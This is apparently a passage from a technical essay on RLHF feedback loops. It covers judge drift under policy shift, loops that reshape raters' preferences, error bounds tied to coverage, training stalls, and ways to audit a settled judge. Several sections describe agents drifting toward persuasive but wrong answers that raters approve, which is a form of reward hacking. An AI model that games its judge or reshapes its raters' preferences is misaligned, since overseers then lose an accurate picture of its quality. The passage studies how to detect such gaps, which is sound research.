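If the labels are correct and complete but the judge is too simple to reproduce them, its best fit depends on which answers people label, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In ordinary RLHF, developers fit the judge to the starting agent's answers, but training then changes the agent's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that, even with unlimited labels, the judge that fits the old answers best is generally not the one that fits the new answers best.

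For example, suppose raters like medium-length answers most and short ones least, but the judge can represent only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The starting agent writes 45 per cent short, 45 per cent medium and 10 per cent long answers. After training, it writes 10 per cent short, 45 per cent medium and 45 per cent long ones. Leaving out pairs of equal length, the labelled pairs would be:

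| Pair | Raters choose | Share of pairs from starting agent (%) | Share of pairs from trained agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | Medium | 69 | 15 |
| Short and long | Long | 15 | 15 |
| Medium and long | Medium | 15 | 69 |

The rule "longer is better" is right on 85 per cent of the starting agent's pairs but only 31 per cent of the trained agent's. The best available judge rates the trained agent's shorter answers higher.

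Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift without new labels, using importance weighting. They multiply each old pair's contribution to the fit by how much more often the current agent would produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\pi_t(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\pi_0(y' \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. In the example, a medium–long pair gets a weight of 4.5, a short–long pair gets 1, and a short–medium pair gets 0.22. With these weights, the old labels count in the same proportions as the trained agent's pairs, and refitting reverses the judge's preference.

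In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers refitted the judge after every 100,000 training samples and measured how often the 8-billion-parameter model preferred the agent's summary to a reference. Compared with standard training, three stages of corrected training raised this win rate from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter agent and from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent for a 6.9-billion-parameter agent. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points.

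The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement. Probability ratios for whole texts can be enormous, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a million-to-one ratio into about 1.014. They also penalise the agent for moving away from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting one. In a single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6 per cent, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 with two stages and 71.7 with three.

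Importance weighting can't supply information about answers that the starting agent almost never gave. It also leaves the judge as simple as before. In the length example, the corrected judge stops pushing the agent towards long answers but would eventually push it past medium-length answers to short ones. Developers would need to keep refitting the judge, or use one that can represent a preference for medium length.

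### Raters whom the loop changes

A music service can discover that a listener likes jazz, or play jazz until the listener comes to like it, and its predictions end up equally accurate either way. Similarly, agreement between a judge and its raters doesn't show whether the loop learned the raters' preferences or produced them. The loop produces them in Wei and colleagues' model of drifting tastes.

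The loop can also change what raters choose without changing what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a simple driving game. They taught all participants the same scoring rules: each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes.

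The routes can reasonably be compared in at least two ways, by adding up the points collected along each or by measuring how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can be better by the first measure and worse by the second.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed one of these measures beside each route but never told participants to use it. Participants' choices still moved towards the displayed measure. Training participants to use a measure had a similar effect, and both effects were statistically significant. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices, but this effect was statistically significant only for some measures and settings.

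Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended these interventions to bring people's choices closer to what the learning algorithm assumes. Displaying a measure usually helped the algorithm recover a reward function that led to good driving. But people's sensitivity to what they are shown could also bias a loop that shows raters the judge's score or the agent's argument. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which annotators changed their labels when they thought the labels would train a system.

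Some influence on raters is legitimate. A reader who sees many clear proofs may come to reject vague ones, and may be right to. Since $h$ is what people would endorse with good information and enough time, new information can move labels closer to it. Repetition and leading questions can also change raters' minds, but they don't provide new information. To detect these influences, developers can randomly vary the wording raters see, and compare regular raters with people who haven't used the model.

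### What imperfect labels can still do

Labels with all these faults can still remove an agent's worst answers. Suppose an agent's answers are 40 per cent right, 30 per cent wrong but persuasive, and 30 per cent nonsense. Raters approve 90 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the nonsense. In each round, developers train the agent to reproduce the mix of answers that raters approved. The result depends on how often raters approve the persuasive wrong answers:

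| Round | Right answers if raters approve 70% of persuasive wrong ones (%) | Right answers if raters approve 95% of persuasive wrong ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 62 | 55 |
| 10 | 94 | 44 |
| 50 | 100 | 8 |

One round cuts nonsense to less than 3 per cent in both cases. After that, the loop moves towards whichever kind of answer raters approve most often. If raters most often approve persuasive wrong answers, approval still rises from 66 to 95 per cent over the 50 rounds, but accuracy peaks early and then collapses.

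This loop can therefore settle on right answers even with imperfect raters, as long as they approve right answers more often than wrong ones, including the wrong ones that training makes more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues' rerun is encouraging because general preferences from Chatbot Arena users were enough to raise accuracy by 23 points once the judge could see the passage.

Occasional outcome checks can also change where the loop settles. Suppose a reliable check replaces the rater's verdict on a random share $c$ of answers. Right answers then pass with probability $0.9 + 0.1c$, and persuasive wrong ones with probability $0.95(1-c)$. Right answers pass more often than persuasive wrong ones once $c$ exceeds about 4.8 per cent. At 5 per cent, the agent would need about 690 rounds to become 90 per cent accurate, but only 31 at 10 per cent. At that higher rate, the agent would eventually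 favour right answers even if raters passed every persuasive wrong answer they judged.

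## Conditions under which convergence would be evidence, and how to test them

If the judge has converged and is accurate, an agent that does nearly as well as possible by the judge's scores must also do nearly as well as possible for people. A short proof makes this precise and shows what developers would have to measure.

### How the judge's error limits the agent's loss

Let human value and the judge's score both run from 0 to 1. Write $V_h(\pi)$ for the average human value of a policy's answers and $V_r(\pi)$ for their average score from the settled judge. Let $\hat\pi$ be the agent and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest human value. The agent's loss is the amount by which it falls below $\pi^*$ in human value:

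$$V_h(\pi^*) - V_h(\hat\pi) = [V_h(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi^*)] + [V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat\pi)] + [V_r(\hat\pi) - V_h(\hat\pi)].$$

Suppose the judge's score is within $\eta$ of human value on every answer. Each outer bracket compares value with score for a single policy, so neither can exceed $\eta$. If no policy scores higher than the agent, the middle bracket can't be positive, and the loss is at most $2\eta$. If the agent's score is $s$ below the highest possible, the loss is at most $2\eta + s$.

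With $\eta = 0.05$, an agent that is optimal for the judge loses at most 0.10. It can lose the full 0.10 if, for example, one answer is worth 0.60 and another 0.50, the judge scores both at 0.55, and the agent picks the worse one.

An error that affects all answers to a prompt equally does no harm, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. Before measuring $\eta$, developers can therefore subtract from each prompt's scores the constant that brings them closest to human value.

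The shortfall $s$ is easy to overlook. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, even a perfectly trained agent scores somewhat lower with the judge. Its score falls below that of $\pi^*$ by at most the penalty's weight times the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the starting model. If the weight is 0.05 and the starting model gives the best answer with probability 0.01, this limit is $0.05 \times 4.6 = 0.23$, more than twice what the judge's error contributes.

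The bound holds for any agent and judge, whether or not they have converged. Convergence makes the bound more useful, because an estimate of $\eta$ applies only to the judge that developers audited. Once the agent and judge stop changing, one audit also covers later rounds.

### When the judge is accurate only on average

No audit can check every answer. What developers can estimate is the judge's average error on a labelled sample. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be answer $y$'s share of the labelled answers to prompt $x$, and let $\eta$ now be the average of $|r - h|$ over those answers. Suppose that neither the agent nor the best policy gives any answer more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the labelled data. Then, for either policy,

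$$|V_h(\pi) - V_r(\pi)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,|r - h| \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,|r - h| \;=\; C\eta.$$

Each outer bracket is now at most $C\eta$, so the loss is at most $2C\eta$, plus any shortfall. In the three-answer example, the coverage factor $C$ is 60, so an average error $\eta$ of only 0.01 gives a bound of 1.2. The loss can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative.

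A more careful argument halves the bound. The judge's errors matter only where the two policies differ, and two probabilities differ by at most the larger one, which here is at most $C\mu$. Bounding both brackets together therefore gives $C\eta$, or 0.6 in this case. This bound can't be improved without more assumptions, as an example shows. Suppose the best answer is worth 0.9 and makes up one sixtieth of the labelled data, but the judge scores it at 0.3, so that the average error is 0.01. An agent that gives a correctly scored answer worth 0.3 is then optimal under the judge's scores and loses exactly 0.6.

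Clever use of the scores can't remove the dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the judge by its average squared error on the starting model's answers. They measure coverage by the ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the starting model's, averaged over the best policy's answers. For any method of choosing answers with the judge's help, they prove that some case has a loss of at least

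$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C \times \text{average squared error}}.$$

With a coverage of 60 and an average squared error of 0.01, that is 0.19.

They also show that the common method of drawing $N$ answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest eventually gets worse as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the judge badly overrates. Their alternative limits how far the chosen answers can depart from the starting model's distribution. It achieves the best possible guarantee and doesn't get worse with more samples. The guarantee still depends on how well the data cover good answers, so this kind of caution relaxes the coverage requirement for the agent but not for the best policy.

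### Five conditions

For the bound to say anything useful about a settled loop, five conditions have to hold:

| Condition | What convergence adds | What can happen without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting outside signal | The influence of a bad starting judge can fade | The loop settles in the same place whatever people want |
| Labels that track human value | Nothing, since a constant mistake is also stable | The judge learns the raters' mistakes |
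| Coverage | The newest labels describe the agent's final answers | The judge stays wrong about answers the agent avoids |
| A judge able to fit the labels | Refitting has stopped helping, so more labels of the same kind won't either | The judge settles on the best of several wrong descriptions |
| An agent close to the judge's optimum | Nothing, unless developers also search for higher scores | Training stalls below the best available score |

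Labels can fail the second condition even if raters never make a mistake, because their comparisons may fit more than one reward function.

When all five conditions hold, convergence can lead to what people want. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified language model. In every round, an annotator makes fresh comparisons of the model's answers, and the model is trained on them with direct preference optimisation. The proof assumes that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, that the model can represent the target policy, that each batch is large enough for the coverage, and that the algorithm solves each round's fitting problem exactly.

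Each update then brings the model closer to the target, and its answers become more informative for the next update. The number of comparisons needed depends on the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$, a limit $R$ on the target's distance from the starting model, and a measure $C$ of how well the data cover the features that the model uses. Labelling only the starting model's answers takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Collecting fresh labels in every round takes on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two methods need about 1,000,000 and 39,000 comparisons, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

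In the theorem, the model's preferences converge to human preferences because the annotator supplies them. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that, with an inexact annotator, the model's preferences converge to the annotator's instead. Their objective also penalizes departures from the starting model, so its optimum isn't quite the policy people would rate highest.

Coverage also helps with a fixed dataset. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, if the data cover the relevant features, the trained policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving the loss takes four times as much data.

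### How much coverage a settled loop has

Fresh labels meet the half of the coverage condition that concerns the agent. In a settled loop, the newest labelled answers come from the policy that developers want to assess, so the agent's coverage factor is 1. The best policy may still give answers that nobody has labelled. Developers can calculate the agent's factor from its probabilities, but not the best policy's, because they don't know what that policy is.

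Mixing in answers from another source helps. If half the labelled answers come from the agent and half from a fixed, varied source, the agent's factor is at most 2, and the best policy's factor is at most twice what it would be with the varied source alone. Kim, Yun and colleagues propose such a mixture, choosing the fixed half to be informative about every feature, and prove that two rounds are then enough in their simplified setting.

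Reweighting old labels is a much weaker substitute. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for their reweighted judge that grows in proportion to the largest weight on any pair. If the agent gives each of two answers 60 times as often as the starting policy did, that pair has a weight of 3,600. Keeping the same bound would then take about 13 million times as many labels as would be needed with no shift.

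### A flat curve with a better answer in reach

An agent can also stop improving far below the judge's highest score. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO and similar methods. In the paper's example, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer, but training drives that answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps, even without sampling noise.

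In the simplest version of REINFORCE, each answer has its own parameter, which the algorithm raises in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and probability 0.1, a good one has a reward of 0.9 and probability 0.5, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.55, so the product is $0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.045$ for the best answer and $0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.175$ for the good one. The good answer's parameter rises more than the best answer's because the good answer is more common.

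If only these two answers are left and the best one's probability has fallen to 0.001, raising it to one half takes about 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.2. Starting from 0.1, it would take about 330. In the first thousand steps from 0.001, the average reward rises by only 0.000004, so the loop would look settled even though the average reward was still about 0.1 below the best answer's reward.

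Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend regularly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest policy. Training can then use a strong penalty at each stage and still reach the highest reward. Kim, Yun and colleagues object to such resets because their effects build up. Suppose two answers score 0.60 and 0.55, the penalty's weight is 0.1, and the starting model gives them equal probability. The odds in favour of the first answer are 1.6 to 1 after one stage and 22,000 to 1 after twenty.

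Both analyses can be right, because they have different targets. Resets reduce the shortfall, but they commit the agent to whichever answer scores highest. If the judge's error is larger than the 0.05 difference between these two answers' scores, that commitment may be a mistake.

Developers can look for a stall by drawing many answers from the starting model and comparing the judge's score for the best one with its score for the agent's usual answer. If the starting model needs six attempts on average to produce a top-scoring answer, 120 draws per prompt will miss one at most 5 per cent of the time. If the best draw scores higher than the agent's answer, that proves a shortfall. A lower score is less conclusive, because the starting model may almost never produce the best answer.

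### Human labels withheld from training

The most direct test of the judge is to have people label a random sample of the settled agent's answers and keep those labels out of training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden answer key in this way to measure the judge–truth gap in the Qwen loop. The number of labels needed depends on the share $p$ of answers that people accept and the desired margin of error $m$:

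$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

| Purpose of the audit | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| Acceptance near 0.9, 95% margin of 5 points | 140 |
| Acceptance near 0.9, 95% margin of 2 points | 860 |
| Acceptance near 0.5, 95% margin of 5 points | 380 |
| Rule out failures above 1 in 100, after finding none | 300 |
| Rule out failures above 1 in 1,000, after finding none | 3,000 |

An audit of 140 answers can reveal a large gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth, but it will usually miss a rare, serious failure. If people and the judge agree on 300 random answers, the judge's error rate is probably below 0.01. But with a coverage factor of 10, even that error rate allows a loss of 0.10.

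Raters' mistakes bias the audit. If raters accept a share $g$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, an acceptance rate of $q$ implies an accuracy of $(q - f)/(g - f)$. With $q = 0.9$, $g = 0.95$ and $f = 0.7$, the true accuracy is 0.8. The correction also multiplies the margin of error by 4, so a 5-point margin takes about 2,200 labels, and more if $f$ and $g$ are uncertain. It may be better to pay for careful verdicts. At half an hour each, 140 labels take 70 hours, which is practical for an audit even if too slow for training.

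Using another model to reduce the human work often increases it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to a model that checks another model's answers, using human labels to estimate $f$ and $g$. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, this needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models, even under ideal assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are correct, a checker can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything, but its judgements are then little help in identifying the wrong answers.

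A model's confidence in its own answers is more helpful for planning the sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many of the labels went to small groups.

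Developers may also want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95 per cent interval loses its guarantee if they do this, because each look is another chance for it to be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid however often developers look. Each answer has a known probability of being sent to a person, which is higher when the human verdict is harder to predict. A label that had a one-in-ten chance of being collected counts ten times. The guarantee relies on these probabilities and holds even if the model judges are biased.

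On data from Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. Looking only once at a fixed sample would require at most about 380 labels for the same width at the 95 per cent level. The method also assumes that the answers come from an unchanging distribution, which is true of a settled agent if the prompts also stay the same, but not of an agent still in training.

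### Answers from other policies

Developers can look for better answers that the agent never gives by collecting answers from the starting model, earlier versions of the agent, unrelated models and people. The judge scores them all, and people rate a random sample from each source. If people rate an answer above the agent's but the judge scores it below, this shows that the loop has converged on an answer that is not the best.

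Labelling low-scoring answers makes the search more efficient, because underrated answers are among them. If one in fifty of these answers is excellent, labelling 150 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding none is evidence only about the sources sampled, and leaves untested any answer that none of those sources would write.

Adding more judges is a poor substitute for these labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with the distribution of human labels on three tasks about whether one statement follows from or explains another. As a panel, the models estimated that distribution about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would have. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised this range only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people. A panel's composition mattered more than its size. In panels of five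 or seven, replacing up to two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones made the panel's errors more varied and slightly improved its accuracy.

### Restarts from different judges

Developers can rerun the loop starting with a judge that has a different bias, such as one that favours short answers if the original favoured long ones. Changing only the random seed is a weaker test because it leaves most of the starting judge's errors in place.

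If the runs settle on different judges, developers can put a lower limit on the error without human labels. Suppose two settled judges differ by 0.20 on average over the same answers, after developers remove any constant offset for each prompt. Their average errors must add up to at least 0.20, so at least one judge has an average error of 0.10 or more, though developers can't tell which one from this comparison.

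Agreement between these runs shows that their different starting points did not affect where they ended up. Other starting points could still lead elsewhere. If a fifth of them do, developers need 14 random restarts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even if every starting point leads to the same limit, as in any contraction, that limit can still be wrong.

Restarts also show how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. If the gap between two runs shrinks from 0.40 to 0.14 in ten rounds, each round preserves about 90 per cent of it, so $k$ is about 0.9. Unlike Hardt's estimate from a single run, this estimate still works in his model when the outside signal changes over time, because changes that affect both runs equally cancel out. For the same reason, two runs can come together without settling. If raters' standards follow a yearly cycle, for example, both judges will end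 up following it.

### Changes in the anchor's weight

The last test is to increase the anchor's weight and let the loop converge again. If the judge's scores change, the loop's own bias was still affecting them. Developers can measure the change by scoring the same answers with the converged judges from before and after the increase.

The scores can move by less than the error that remains. The earlier calculation of the anchor's effect assumed accurate labels, a new bias of 0.02 each round and 90 per cent of the old error carried over. Under those assumptions, raising the anchor's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the settled error from 0.095 to 0.057. Developers see the scores move by 0.038, which is less than the judge's remaining error of 0.057.

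If the scores don't move, the anchor and the loop may have the same error. Suppose the loop again carries over 90 per cent of the old error each round and adds a bias of 0.01, so that without an anchor the error would settle at 0.10. If raters also overrate the same answers by 0.10, the error settles at 0.10 whatever the anchor's weight. The limit also doesn't change if the labels never include the answers that the judge gets wrong. Labels on other policies' answers can reveal the missing coverage, but revealing the shared error requires raters with more time or better information than those who supply the anchor.
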